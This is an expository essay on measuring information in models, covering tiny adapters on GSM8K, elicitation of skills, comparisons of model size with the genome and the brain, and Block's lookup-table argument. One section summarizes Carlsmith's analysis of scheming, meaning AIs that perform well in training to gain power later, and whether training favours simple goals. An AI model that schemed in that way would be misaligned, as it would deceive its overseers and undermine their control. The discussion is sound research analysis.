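Adapters don't need a capable base model to memorize. When Tan, Du and Feng let an adapter adjust the overall scale of the outputs, it stored slightly more on a base with random weights than on a trained one. The base matters much more for mathematics. Vergara-Browne and colleagues never got an untrained copy of Olmo3-7B above 1.1% on GSM8K, however long a program they used, while the pretrained model reached 67.6%.

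### Why learning by imitation took larger updates

Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce worked solutions, did much worse than reinforcement learning with so few numbers. In experiments by Morris and colleagues, it reached 83% on GSM8K with 13 numbers and 84% with 120. It needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well as reinforcement learning.

Morris and colleagues suggest that this is because the supervised loss counts every token of a solution, including phrasing unrelated to the answer. An adapter has to use capacity on all of it. In reinforcement learning, the only outside information about an attempt is whether it succeeded, which is at most one bit. Three passes through GSM8K with four attempts per problem give at most 90,000 bits, and most of those are redundant.

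An experiment by Tan, Du and Feng fits this explanation. They trained the same adapter on three-digit addition with supervised training and with reinforcement learning, and accuracy was about equal. The supervised adapter held about 193 bits that were specific to its 2,000 training examples, and the reinforcement-learning adapter held about 57. They also hid random two-digit codes in the training data for another task. Supervised training stored 92% of the information in those codes, while reinforcement learning stored none, because the model hardly ever produced a correct code to be rewarded for.

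A setting of 13 numbers scores 91%, so the larger updates that supervised training needs don't show that the skill itself takes more bits. Supervised training doesn't find this setting because it optimises a different objective.

### Selecting a skill or learning one

Thirteen numbers are too few to contain a method for solving word problems. The natural explanation is that the base model already had the method, and the adapter only made the model use it. Researchers call this elicitation, as opposed to teaching a new skill. Morris and colleagues consider this explanation and suggest that the adapter may only change the model's style, for example by making it write longer solutions.

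Morris and colleagues found that Llama models needed adapters with about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and that Llama models barely improved with fewer than five. One possible reason is contamination. Morris and colleagues cite work by Wu and colleagues suggesting that Qwen's earlier training included test problems or very similar ones. If so, part of what the adapter brings out in Qwen is memory of similar problems rather than a general skill.

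The difference could also arise because reinforcement learning can only reward solutions that a model already produces. In the experiments by Kulkarni and colleagues, Llama 3.1-8B solved about 3% of the training problems at the start of training, while Qwen2.5-7B solved 42%. In 90% of cases, all four of Llama's attempts at a problem got the same reward, which provides no training signal. A small gain on Llama could therefore mean either that the model lacks the skill or that it succeeded too rarely for training to find it.

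*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also argues that reinforcement learning selects among abilities the base model already has. In its experiments, an adapter trained on only 100 problems to imitate a reinforcement-trained model matched that model's accuracy. But these adapters had far more than 13 numbers, and scaled to the running example they would have 22 to 39 million.

The training method alone doesn't show whether a skill is new. As *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out, good demonstrations can teach a model things it would never have produced, while reinforcement learning may only amplify what it already does. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* instead measures the information that a model has absorbed and can use on new examples. It uses the loss-curve estimate of epiplexity, but subtracts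 the length of new answers rather than that of the training answers.

Using this measure, *Bits That Count* reports that eliciting a skill takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and sometimes only a few bits from a single example. This conclusion would be circular if "elicited" just meant "learned from little information", but the paper also includes controlled experiments that varied whether a model had relevant knowledge beforehand. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the gap between the base model and full fine-tuning, but recovering 95% took thousands or tens of thousands.

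### A prompt is a description too

A short prompt can change a model's behaviour as much as an adapter can. At 8 bits per character, "Show all of your working." takes up 200 bits, almost as many as the 13-number adapter. "Answer in French." has 17 characters and takes up 136 bits, but it works only on a model that already knows French, so 136 bits is not the size of the skill.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues compared prompts, training examples and adapters by counting the bits in each complete program. They left out the Python libraries, which they treated as part of the computer, and used the base model itself to compress the prompts and examples. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on GSM8K. None of the pretrained models they tested scored above 29.6% on their own. The shortest useful programs were mostly prompts, while programs with training examples did best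 at medium lengths and adapters did best at the longest.

Some of the longer programs may reflect the methods more than the tasks. The pretrained SmolLM3 has 3 billion weights, and its GSM8K score levelled off only when the program reached about 50 billion bits. That is roughly the size of the model at 16 bits per weight, so the program was probably a complete set of new weights. After the developers trained the model further, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits barely improved the score. But that training included GSM8K's training problems, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the drop in program length.

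### How many bits a goal takes

The same question comes up in arguments about what goals an AI might acquire. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines whether advanced AIs might scheme, meaning perform well in training in order to gain power later. One argument for expecting this assumes that training favours simple goals. Many different goals would give an AI a reason to scheme, and some of them may be simpler than the goals developers want.

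In *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, the part of the report that assesses this argument, Carlsmith distinguishes several meanings of "simple". Re-writing simplicity is the length of the network's algorithm when rewritten in a programming language such as Python. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger uses this notion, which is close to Kolmogorov complexity and depends on the choice of language. Parameter simplicity is the number of weights the network uses for the algorithm. Carlsmith finds this more useful, because an algorithm that needs fewer weights leaves more of them free to improve performance. People sometimes call a hypothesis simple when they mean only that it was more probable to begin with. Carlsmith calls this trivial simplicity and warns that it gives no information about the algorithm.

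Carlsmith estimates how many weights a simpler goal could save in a model with a trillion of them, assuming that at most 1% represent concepts as complex as "honesty". If the model knows at least 10,000 such concepts, each takes at most a million weights on average. A goal that didn't need the concept of honesty would therefore save at most about a millionth of the model's weights.

Even this is too much, because a schemer also has to understand honesty, helpfulness and whatever else its training rewards. The concepts are in the network either way, so all that matters is how many extra weights it takes to turn one into a goal. Carlsmith imagines a model with 2^50 concepts, about a million billion, so a 50-bit label is enough to pick out any one of them. At one weight per bit, even a zero-length label would save only 50 weights, or one part in 20 billion of the model. In the running example,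 50 bits would be one part in 2.6 billion of the file.

Whether such a small saving matters depends on how training favours simplicity. If simpler goals help only by freeing up weights, saving 50 weights is negligible. If training instead chose programs as Solomonoff's ideal learner does, with each extra bit halving the probability, a goal with a description 50 bits shorter would be about 10^15 times as likely, however large the rest of the network. Carlsmith doesn't assume that training works this way. In the parity experiment by Shaw and colleagues, training ended with over 3,000 times as many bits as the short solution, which suggests that real training is much less exact.

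With a very strong preference for simple goals, training might give even an AI that had only ever collected gold coins the goal "maximize hydrogen", if that happened to be the simplest long-term goal. Carlsmith is sceptical of such predictions, and notes that scheming could require extra weights for reasoning about when to cooperate and when to defect. He concludes that schemers probably can have simpler goals, other things equal, but that the difference may be very small. The 50-bit label is illustrative and does not come from measuring goals in a real network.

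### From conditional bits to the complexity of a skill

Vergara-Browne and colleagues define the information that a model contains about a task as

I(T, δ; θ) = C(T, δ) − C(T, δ | θ)

Experiments with prompts and adapters give upper bounds on the last term only. The full complexity of the skill, C(T, δ), is the length of the shortest program that solves the task without a model, and nobody knows how to estimate it well. A skill with a low conditional length may be very complex or very simple. Suppose a file contains two separate networks, one that translates and one that plays chess, plus a switch. One bit is enough to choose between them, no matter how many bits translation or chess takes.

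The 208-bit figure also means little on its own, because the code that applies the adapter is longer than the adapter. Comparing adapters that use the same code is safer.

Conditional length does help to predict whether a result will hold up on new problems. By the theorem mentioned earlier, if a 208-bit adapter is trained on 7,500 problems, its error rate should be at most about √(208/15,000), or 12 percentage points, higher on new problems than on the training problems. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA to derive guarantees of this kind. They assume that the base model didn't depend on the training problems, so contamination would undermine them.

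The number of bits separating two behaviours also indicates how easily someone with the weights can bring out an ability. If a prompt of a few hundred bits can make a model do something dangerous, keeping the fine-tuned version private offers little protection.

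## Comparing a model's size with a genome or a brain

People often compare the size of an AI model with that of a human being, but the human's size can range from about a megabyte to thousands of terabytes, depending on what is being measured.

### Is a human simpler than Microsoft Word?

A person's genome, the DNA in each cell, takes less storage than a word processor. It has about 6.2 billion letters, counting the copies from both parents. DNA uses four letters, so each takes 2 bits, and the whole genome takes 12.4 billion bits, or 1.55 GB. Microsoft Word takes up 2.1 GB, and the weight file in the running example takes up 16 GB.

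The useful part of the genome may be much smaller. The copies from the two parents are nearly identical, so storing one in full and listing the differences would cut the total almost in half. Natural selection also seems to preserve only about 10% of the letters, while the rest change at random with no noticeable effect. That 10% comes to 155 MB. (Biologists disagree about how much DNA is useful. By one broad definition, about 80% of it does something.)

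A genome can't hold an unlimited amount of useful information, because copying errors destroy it and only selection restores it. Suppose an organism has T offspring, each of its L letters has a probability μ of being wrong in a copy, and every error is fatal. To survive, the lineage needs an average of at least one perfect copy per generation:

T(1 − μ)^L ≥ 1

With four offspring and one error per 1,000 letters, L can't exceed about 1,390. Real cells copy DNA far more accurately, but the same kind of limit applies. Software has no such limit, so Word can grow with every version.

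One objection to the comparison is that DNA does nothing without a cell to read it. A lizard's DNA in a human egg almost certainly wouldn't grow into a lizard, so the egg must contribute something. Word also needs an operating system and a processor, but a program's length depends on the machine that runs it, and nobody knows how long an interpreter for DNA would be. The laws of physics might take little space to state, but the interpreter would also need a description of the egg and an impossible amount of computing time. But the genome encodes most of the machinery that reads it, so adding the size of the whole cell would count much of the same information twice.

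Word is also far from its shortest possible form. Its developers care much more about cost, speed and bugs than about size, and in the early 1990s it fit on around ten floppy disks, or about 14 MB. Programs written to be small can be far smaller. The 3D shooting game .kkrieger, which has several weapons and kinds of enemy, takes up less than 100 kB. Both 1.55 GB and 2.1 GB are therefore only upper bounds, and comparing them can't show which of the two things is more complex.

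### What development and learning can add

A fertilized egg grows into a body with trillions of cells, but this doesn't mean that development creates complexity that the genome lacks. The video game Minecraft similarly builds a huge landscape from a single number, called a seed. A player who wants a particular arrangement of hills and caves that takes 100 bits to specify would have to try about 2^100 seeds to find it. The game can generate any amount of detail, but it can't generate the details that somebody wants unless the seed or the code specifies them.

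Protein folding is very hard to simulate, but a random gene produces a useless protein, so the information about which proteins work has to come from DNA that selection has preserved. The information for some behaviour must come from DNA too. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) describes closely related species of deer mice that dig burrows of different lengths and shapes. Mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dug burrows like those of their biological parents.

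Learning can add information from the outside world. The upper bound on the information in a trained network therefore includes its training data, and the bound for an adult brain includes everything the person has experienced and chance events during growth. The genome limits how much specific design a person inherits, but not how complex the adult can become.

The genome doesn't have to encode a signal that the environment reliably provides. An animal that always grows up with its parents, for example, doesn't need genes that describe what they look like. *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution* (2022) calls this developmental compression.

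### Genomes and training code, brains and weights

A genome is therefore more like a network's starting weights and the code that sets up and trains the network than like the finished weight file, which corresponds to an adult brain. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) similarly compares the brain's initial wiring, which development unpacks from the genome, to a network's tables of weights.

A genome could list every connection only for a very small nervous system. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table showing which neurons connect to which needs 302² ≈ 91,000 bits, and its genome can hold about 200 million. The human brain has about 10^11 neurons. Identifying one of them takes log₂ 10^11 ≈ 37 bits, so Zador calculates that a list of 10^14 connections would take 3.7 × 10^15 bits, or about 460 TB. Zador says this exceeds the human genome's capacity by six orders of magnitude or more,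 but the same figures give a factor of about 600,000.

The genome must therefore contain rules for wiring the brain rather than a list of connections. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck, and the computer scientist Eric Baum has built a theory of understanding on a similar idea. The 460 TB is the length of a list that could describe any wiring. The wiring of a newborn brain must have a much shorter description, apart from details that arose by chance, because a genome of 1.55 GB or less was enough to guide its construction.

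A genome is only partly like training code, because it also contains the results of a kind of training. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders hatch ready to hunt. Zador argues that evolution extracts regularities from the experience of many ancestors, so training a network from random weights has to do the work of both evolution and learning. Some of the information in a model's weights would then correspond to information in a genome.

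*The Genomic Code* (2024) goes further and describes the genome itself as a network. Its units are genes, which switch one another on or off through connections whose strengths evolution adjusts. On this view, the genome is like a small network that generates a much larger one.

*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) describes a pair of networks like this. The larger one had about 600,000 weights and classified handwritten digits. Each of its units had a binary label, loosely modelled on the molecules that guide growing nerve cells. The smaller network, with about 2,000 weights, took the labels of two units and returned the strength of the connection between them. Shuvaev and colleagues trained the large network for a few steps, trained the small one to reproduce its weights, copied the reproduced weights back into the large network, and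 repeated the process.

The small network eventually generated a large one that classified 94% of new digits correctly before any training of its own. Full training reached about 98%. When the small network was a thousandth of the size of the large one, accuracy was 79%. Shuffling the generated weights reduced accuracy to chance, so their arrangement mattered. On colour photographs in ten categories, a 92-fold reduction in size gave 76% accuracy, compared with 89% for full training.

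Like the addition network, these networks had far more weights than their tasks needed. But the process searched for large networks that were easy to compress, so the result doesn't show that an existing language model would compress as well. The real genome's reduction is also hundreds of times greater than the reduction in these networks. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) used the same approach and found networks that performed as well as directly trained ones and were much more compressible. With direct training, the weights within each module were harder to compress for the easier of the two tasks, so even the compressed size of a trained network may be a poor guide to how hard its task is.

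### Counting synapses

The usual way to estimate an adult brain's size in bits is to multiply its number of synapses, the connections between neurons, by the number of bits each one holds.

Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, estimated how many bits a synapse can store by studying a block of rat brain measuring 6 × 6 × 5 thousandths of a millimetre. They looked for places where the same nerve fibre formed two synapses on the same branch of another neuron. The two synapses have received the same signals, so they should be equally strong, and any difference shows how imprecisely the brain sets their strength. Strength is hard to measure directly, but it closely follows the size of the spine, the small bump on which the synapse sits.

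In 17 pairs of spines from three animals, the sizes within each pair typically varied by only about 8%. The largest spines were 60 times the size of the smallest, a range that fits about 26 distinguishable sizes, or log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits. A stricter standard for telling sizes apart gave 23 sizes, or 4.5 bits. Bartol and colleagues call their figure a lower bound on what a synapse can store. It comes from a small sample in one part of the rat brain, so applying it to the whole human brain is a large extrapolation.

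At 4.7 bits each, 10^14 synapses come to 4.7 × 10^14 bits, or 59 TB. The number of synapses is also uncertain. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) cites averages from 1,000 to about 30,000 synapses per neuron. Nowinski calculates that a complete list of synapses would take between 0.14 and 95 petabytes (1 petabyte is 1,000 TB), depending on these counts and on whether the list includes each synapse's position and size.

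The 4.7 bits also measure a synapse's precision, not how much useful information it contains, and the two can differ greatly, as they do for a network's weights. *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* starts with 5 to 10 bits per synapse and divides by ten to allow for redundancy. With a higher count of 10^15 synapses, the total is about 10^15 bits, or 125 TB. But the factor of ten is an assumption, and a much larger factor would be hard to rule out.

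### Measuring what people remember

In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer avoided the problem by testing memory instead of counting synapses. Merkle (1988) explains in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* that Landauer analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words and music, then took tests minutes or days later. Many of the tests were multiple choice, so even a vague memory could help. Comparing their scores with those of people who hadn't seen or heard the material showed how much they had remembered.

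Landauer's estimates of how much people remember were all close to 2 bits per second of study. His estimate for careful reading was 1.2 bits per second, from 180 words a minute at 0.4 bits each. At that rate, a person would take in about 1.8 billion bits over 70 years of 16-hour days. Allowing for forgetting reduced the total to about 1.4 billion, and Landauer settled on a round figure of a billion bits, or 125 MB.

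This figure counts only what people need to pass the tests. To convert picture recognition into bits, Landauer imagined that the brain stores each picture as a short random code. A 14-bit code can distinguish about 16,000 pictures, but a person may remember much more about a picture than they need to recognize it. The tests also didn't cover physical skills such as riding a bicycle. In reply to a critique published in 1988, Landauer said he had estimated how much people remember, not their underlying capacities.

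Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, give a higher limit based on behaviour. They estimate that people process about 10 bits per second, which would add up to 1.8 GB over the same 70 years. According to Scientific American, they calculated that everything a person learns in a lifetime would fit on a small thumb drive.

However, they estimate that the senses gather about a billion bits per second, or around 184,000 TB over those 70 years. The lifetime limit holds only if what people learn has to pass through the slow channel, and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton has suggested that it doesn't. The brain has about 10^14 synapses and a life lasts about 10^9 seconds, so the brain has to set some 100,000 synapses per second. Hinton argues that only raw perception provides enough data to do this.

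### Knowledge of a language

In *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) estimated how much an English speaker has to learn about the language. For each part of language, they compared the possibilities a learner starts with to the uncertainty that remains after learning. They assumed a vocabulary of 40,000 words and idioms.

| Part of language | How they estimated it | Best guess in bits |
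|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 50 sounds at 15 bits each | 750 |
| Sounds of words | 10 bits per word | 400,000 |
| Meanings of words | 300 dimensions per word at 1 bit each | 12,000,000 |
| Frequency of words | 2 bits per word | 80,000 |
| Grammar | Choosing the right structure for 111 varied sentences | 697 |

The total is about 12.5 million bits (1.6 MB), with a range from 0.8 million to 40.8 million bits. Meanings account for 96% of it, so the result depends heavily on the assumed 300 dimensions. Mollica and Piantadosi also made a lower estimate, which assumes that children are born with all 40,000 concepts and only have to match them to words. There are 40,000! ways to do this, and choosing one takes log₂(40,000!) ≈ 554,000 bits.

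The grammar figure is so low partly because it assumes the learner already knows that sentences have a tree structure. More importantly for a comparison with AI, the total leaves out knowledge of which words are likely to follow others, which is what a language model is trained to predict.

### One model beside seven figures

The table compares the 16 GB file with these estimates. The last row comes from Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for simulating a brain, which Gwern discusses in *How Complex Are Individual Differences?*. That estimate assumes 10^15 connections at 8 bytes each.

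| Description of a human being | Size | The 16 GB file is about |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of English | 1.6 MB | 10,000 times larger |
| Lifetime memory, by Landauer's estimate | 125 MB | 130 times larger |
| Part of the genome that selection preserves | 155 MB | 100 times larger |
| Whole genome | 1.55 GB | 10 times larger |
| Strengths of 10^14 synapses | 59 TB | 3,700 times smaller |
| List of 10^14 connections | 460 TB | 29,000 times smaller |
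| Simulation of every neuron and connection | 8,000 TB | 500,000 times smaller |

The same roadmap estimates that a map of the connections between 100,000 brain regions would take only 30 MB, while a record of every molecule would take about 3 × 10^14 TB. A model can therefore look larger or smaller than a human brain, depending on the level of detail chosen for the comparison.

### How much individuals differ

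Describing the difference between two people's brains could take far fewer bits than describing either brain in full. Gwern asks how many bits it would take to turn an average brain into a particular person's. This is a conditional description length, like the size of an adapter when the base model is already available.

Genetic differences between people are small. A person typically has about 5 million small mutations and 2,500 larger ones relative to a reference genome. Listing them takes 125 MB with one method and might take only a few megabytes with better ones. Many genetic tests cover about 500,000 common variants, which fit in about 100 kB because each has only three possible values. Gwern also points out that people are fairly predictable. In twin studies, genes account for about half of the variation in an average trait, and many other traits are correlated with one another.

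Accounting for half of a trait's variation doesn't provide much information, though. If a trait follows a bell curve and a predictor accounts for a share R² of its variation, the predictor saves −½ log₂(1 − R²) bits, which is half a bit per trait when R² = 0.5. The traits in these studies, such as height, personality scores and income, also don't measure what a person remembers.

Adding Landauer's 125 MB for memories to 125 MB for genetic differences gives 250 MB, less than 0.001% of the 59 TB for synaptic strengths. This total might be too high, because people share many memories, including most of their language. But the total also assumes that Landauer's estimate captures most of what makes people different, which nobody has shown.

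An exact copy would need far more information. Bartol and colleagues found that synapses formed by one nerve fibre on different branches were no more alike in size than random pairs. An average brain would probably help little in predicting such details in a particular person. Gwern doubts that all these details matter, since people give different answers to the same questions on different days, and patients with severe epilepsy typically recover well after surgeons disconnect or remove half of the brain. So Gwern's conclusion is plausible for a copy that behaves much like the original, but not for one that matches it synapse by synapse.

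### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison matches things at the same stage, so a model's trained weights should be compared with an adult brain and its training recipe with a genome. An adult brain with 10^14 synapses has 12,500 times as many connections as the running example has weights. If the training code takes up 100 kB, the 155 MB of preserved DNA is about 1,500 times as long, although the genome also has to contain instructions for building the rest of the body.

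The two figures must also measure the same thing, so Landauer's billion bits should be compared with the facts a model can store rather than with its file size. At 2 bits per weight, the running example could store up to 16 billion bits, 16 times Landauer's estimate of what a person remembers. Dividing a billion bits by 10^14 synapses gives only 0.00001 bits per synapse. Landauer suspected that the brain achieves its abilities by using its capacity liberally. Other possible explanations are that most synapses serve functions memory tests don't measure, such as vision and movement, or that the tests miss most of what people retain.

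The comparison also depends on what each description needs in order to work. A weight file needs only a short program to run it and a vocabulary, whereas a genome needs a living cell and, to produce an adult, years of experience. Counting that experience would add a vast amount of sensory data to the genome's side of the comparison.

The last condition is that the model and the brain should do the same job. The running example may be able to use dozens of languages, but it can't control a body climbing stairs, as a brain can. Go allows a narrower comparison because programs and people both play it. Gwern estimates that the network of AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go better than any human, takes up about 300 MB. If a champion's brain held a petabyte and stored Go knowledge as efficiently as the network does, that knowledge would fill about 0.00003% of it. Nobody can check this yet, because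 nobody can locate and measure the part of a champion's brain that stores Go.

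## Whether a compact program is evidence of understanding

A champion's knowledge of Go could be a vast list of positions with the best move for each, or a set of general methods for finding good moves. Most people would say that a player with the methods understands the game and a player with only the list doesn't, even if both always made the same moves. Philosophers have long argued about the same contrast in programs that hold conversations, and much of that argument depends on the size of the program.

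### Block's memorizing machine

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine. The machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell which is which. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that would pass an hour-long test without any intelligence. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour, so in principle a huge team could write a sensible reply to every remark the judge might make in any of them. The machine stores these replies as a tree. The judge's first remark selects a branch, and the machine prints the reply stored there. Each later remark selects a smaller branch in the same way until the hour is up.

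Block uses this machine to argue against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. The machine has that capacity, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because any wit in its replies belongs to the people who wrote them. He concludes that intelligence also depends on how a system produces its behaviour.

Block would accept Martians with a very different psychology from ours as intelligent, and rules out only certain kinds of process, such as looking up stored replies. Block thinks a machine that works by looking up replies lacks a "richness" of information processing. This richness may have something to do with abstract principles of learning and problem solving, but Block admits he has no fuller account of it.

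### How long the table could talk

The obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. By Block's rough count, an hour of talk contains 100 sentences, each chosen from 10^15 that make sense, which gives 10^1,500 possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because one imaginable counterexample is enough to refute a definition.

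The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts this as a matter of logic. But a judge who faces a real machine can also rely on physics. A table needs at least one bit for each conversation it covers, and there are about 2^n conversations with an information content of n bits. A table with S bits of storage can therefore cover conversations of at most

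n = log₂ S

Shieber assumes that each smallest meaningful volume of space in the universe could store one bit, which gives about 10^184 bits, and rounds this up to 10^200. The base-2 logarithm of 10^200 is about 664, so a lookup table that size could cover conversations of about 664 bits. English carries roughly 1 bit per character, or 5 per word, so the table could cover only about 130 words, or 40 seconds of speech. With 10^1,200 bits of storage, it could still cover only about four minutes.

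*There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) gives an even lower limit on how long a memorizing machine could hold a conversation. A machine that filled the universe would take billions of years to fetch some of its replies. Counting only storage that a signal can reach during the conversation cuts the limit to about 27 seconds. Physicists also have reason to think that a region's surface area, rather than its volume, limits the information inside it, which lowers the limit to about 18 seconds. A store with a radius of one mile, holding a trillion bits in every cubic centimetre, could support 5.6 seconds of conversation.

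A judge sees only a few conversations, but the argument concerns all the ones that could have happened. Shieber closes this gap with statistics. A machine that can handle fewer than half of all possible conversations has less than an e^(−k/16) chance of doing well in at least three quarters of k randomly chosen ones. That bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. Covering only half of the conversations hardly helps a lookup table, because halving the number of entries saves just enough space to make the conversations one bit longer.

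Block suggested that matter might be infinitely divisible somewhere, so that a lookup table of any size could fit inside a head. Shieber replied that the surface-area limit holds however finely matter divides. Block's point still holds as a matter of logic, but it gives no reason to suspect that an actual machine is a lookup table.

### What 16 GB of replies would cover

The running example is much easier to judge, because its storage is a file on a disk. If each reply takes 100 bits, about 20 words at Shieber's rate, the 16 GB file has room for

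128 billion ÷ 100 = 1.28 billion replies

and log₂ of 1.28 billion is about 30. A table of this size could therefore answer every input of only about 30 bits, or six words. Short remarks are harder to predict, character for character, than long passages, so it would probably run out even sooner. Doubling the file would add one bit, a fifth of a word.

A 20-word question contains about 100 bits, so there are about 10^30 possible 20-word questions. Block cites the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are also about 10^30 grammatical 20-word sentences. The file has room for one reply for every 10^21 such questions. If a model of this size answers a random sample of them well, it must be computing its answers.

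However, the sample has to be random. Shieber compares a test on familiar topics to a "cooked demo", in which the questioner asks only what the program can handle. A published benchmark has a similar weakness, because its questions may have been in the training data. The answers to 1,000 questions, at 100 bits each, take up 12.5 kB, less than a millionth of the file, so a high score does not rule out memorization, however small the model is.

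### Why efficiency matters

Aaronson (2011) argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that a computer could in principle hold a conversation. If two people could exchange at most 10^20 bits before deciding that they were both conscious, a finite lookup table could contain every reply that either of them might give. A sceptic therefore has to claim that any program for conversation needs an astronomical amount of time, memory or code. Aaronson doubts that anyone could prove this with current mathematics.

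Some philosophers have used the same distinction to defend the idea of machine understanding. They agree that a giant table wouldn't understand anything, but argue that if a compact, efficient program behaved the same way, we could explain its small size only by supposing that it represents abstract concepts and can learn and reason. Aaronson finds this argument extremely interesting, but is reluctant to conclude that a program could be conscious just because it is efficient.

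One of Block's two replies is that a limit on size is a condition on what happens inside the machine, so anyone who adds it has conceded that behaviour isn't enough. Shieber grants that the condition is internal, but argues that a conversation can test for it. Anyone can look up the size of a weight file without such a test.

Block's other reply is that avoiding an explosion in size isn't enough for intelligence. A computer that predicted what a person would type by calculating the path of every particle in the person's body would be vastly larger than 16 GB, but it wouldn't have to grow with the length of the conversation. Block thinks it would be calculating particle paths rather than thinking. This example is much less convincing than the table, because the simulation reproduces everything that happens in the person's brain, including whatever makes the person intelligent.

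### Could the table have a mind?

In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, McDermott (2013) challenges the assumption, shared by nearly everyone in this debate, that the lookup table itself has no mind.

McDermott starts with a program that simulates Aunt Bertha's thinking well enough to have beliefs and intentions, leaving aside conscious experience. The program runs in a loop, reading a remark, updating its memory and replying. Compilers, which translate programs into forms that run faster, sometimes "unroll" a loop by writing out its repetitions one after another. Because the conversation lasts an hour and the number of possible remarks is finite, a compiler with unlimited space could unroll the whole program and work out every reply in advance. Only a set of rules would remain, each giving the reply to a particular series of remarks. This is Block's table,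 which McDermott estimates would have about 10^17,500 entries. No step changes the program's behaviour, and McDermott sees no point at which its mental states could have disappeared.

McDermott prefers this origin to Block's team of writers because a compiler has no mental states to pass on. If people write all the replies, McDermott argues, the judge is talking to those people with a delay, much as if they were replying by radio.

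The argument isn't conclusive, since many small steps can add up to a large change. Here they change when the work happens. The original program works out a reply after the judge speaks, while the finished table only retrieves one that the compiler worked out earlier. If understanding is part of working out what to say, it took place during the compilation. Still, McDermott gives a good reason not to dismiss every table immediately, because a lot of thought can go into producing a table's entries.

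Aunt Bertha's program and the unrolled table compute the same function f, so K(f) is the same for both. Even the complete table has a description hardly longer than the original program, because the program and a compiler are enough to generate it. Kolmogorov complexity therefore can't be used to tell the table from the program. The size that matters here is how much storage each needs to run, which for a language model is the size of the weight file.

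### Baum's thesis

In *What Is Thought?* (2004), the computer scientist Eric Baum argues that the mind is a complex but compact program that exploits the compact structure of the world. For example, a few laws of motion cover many different falling objects, so a program that contains those laws doesn't need a table with a separate entry for each object. On this view, understanding something means having a short routine that captures how it works and makes it possible to act on it.

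The theorem about error rates from the section on measures of program length gives some support to the idea that a compact program is evidence of understanding. A rough illustration treats the running example's 160 billion training tokens as n independent examples, although they aren't independent. With a program length K of 128 billion bits, the error rate on new examples could be up to √(K/2n), or 63 percentage points, higher than on the training data, so the bound guarantees very little. With K at 8 billion bits, the extrapolated length of the 1 GB requential code, the bound falls to 16 points. Compactness is therefore evidence that a program will keep working on similar data, but most people mean more than that by understanding.

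In a review of Baum's book *What Is Thought?*, Laakso objects that WinZip compresses files without capturing any meaning. Baum could reply that WinZip compresses too little, but Laakso asks why a better WinZip should understand anything. Part of the answer is that better compression requires a different kind of program. Ordinary compressors mostly exploit repeated strings and common characters, which works only up to a point. To predict the last word of a detective story, a program would need some information about the plot.

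Compressing a small amount of text is a poor test of understanding. On the gigabyte of Wikipedia that Delétang and colleagues used, gzip gives a much smaller total than Llama 2 when the weights are counted, but that doesn't mean gzip understands more. Baum's thesis needs a range of data large enough for a detailed model to save more space than its own description takes up.

ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, is a harder case. It imitates a psychiatrist in about 200 lines of code. If someone types "My father is afraid of everybody", it finds the keyword "father" and asks what else comes to mind about him. It can also change "you" to "I" and store earlier remarks to bring up later. Weizenbaum's secretary once asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

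At 40 characters per line, ELIZA takes up about 64,000 bits, enough for a table of 640 replies. Yet it can respond to an unlimited number of remarks, so it must compute its answers. Block calls it "totally without intelligence", and few people would disagree. A program that responds to more remarks than a table of its size could cover is therefore computing its replies, but it may only be matching keywords.

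ELIZA fails when someone asks it to divide 40,803 by 203 or explain a joke. Baum's thesis is more plausible if a compact program must also handle a wide range of situations, including ones its designers didn't foresee. Even then, the thesis is a proposed definition of understanding, not a proof that compactness produces it. Someone who thinks understanding requires conscious experience would have no reason to accept that definition.

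### A blurry copy of the web

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang took a much less flattering view of compression in his New Yorker article *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023). JPEG, a lossy image format, saves space by discarding detail and filling in an approximation when someone opens the picture. Chiang suggests that a language model similarly keeps much of the information on the web but not the exact words. The missing detail is hard to notice because the model fills the gaps with fluent sentences. This would also explain "hallucinations", the false answers that models sometimes give to factual questions.

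The running example fits this picture in one respect. It can store at most about 3.6 GB of arbitrary information, while its training text takes up 57 GB even when compressed. It could therefore hold at most about 6% of the text exactly, and the rest must be approximate or missing.

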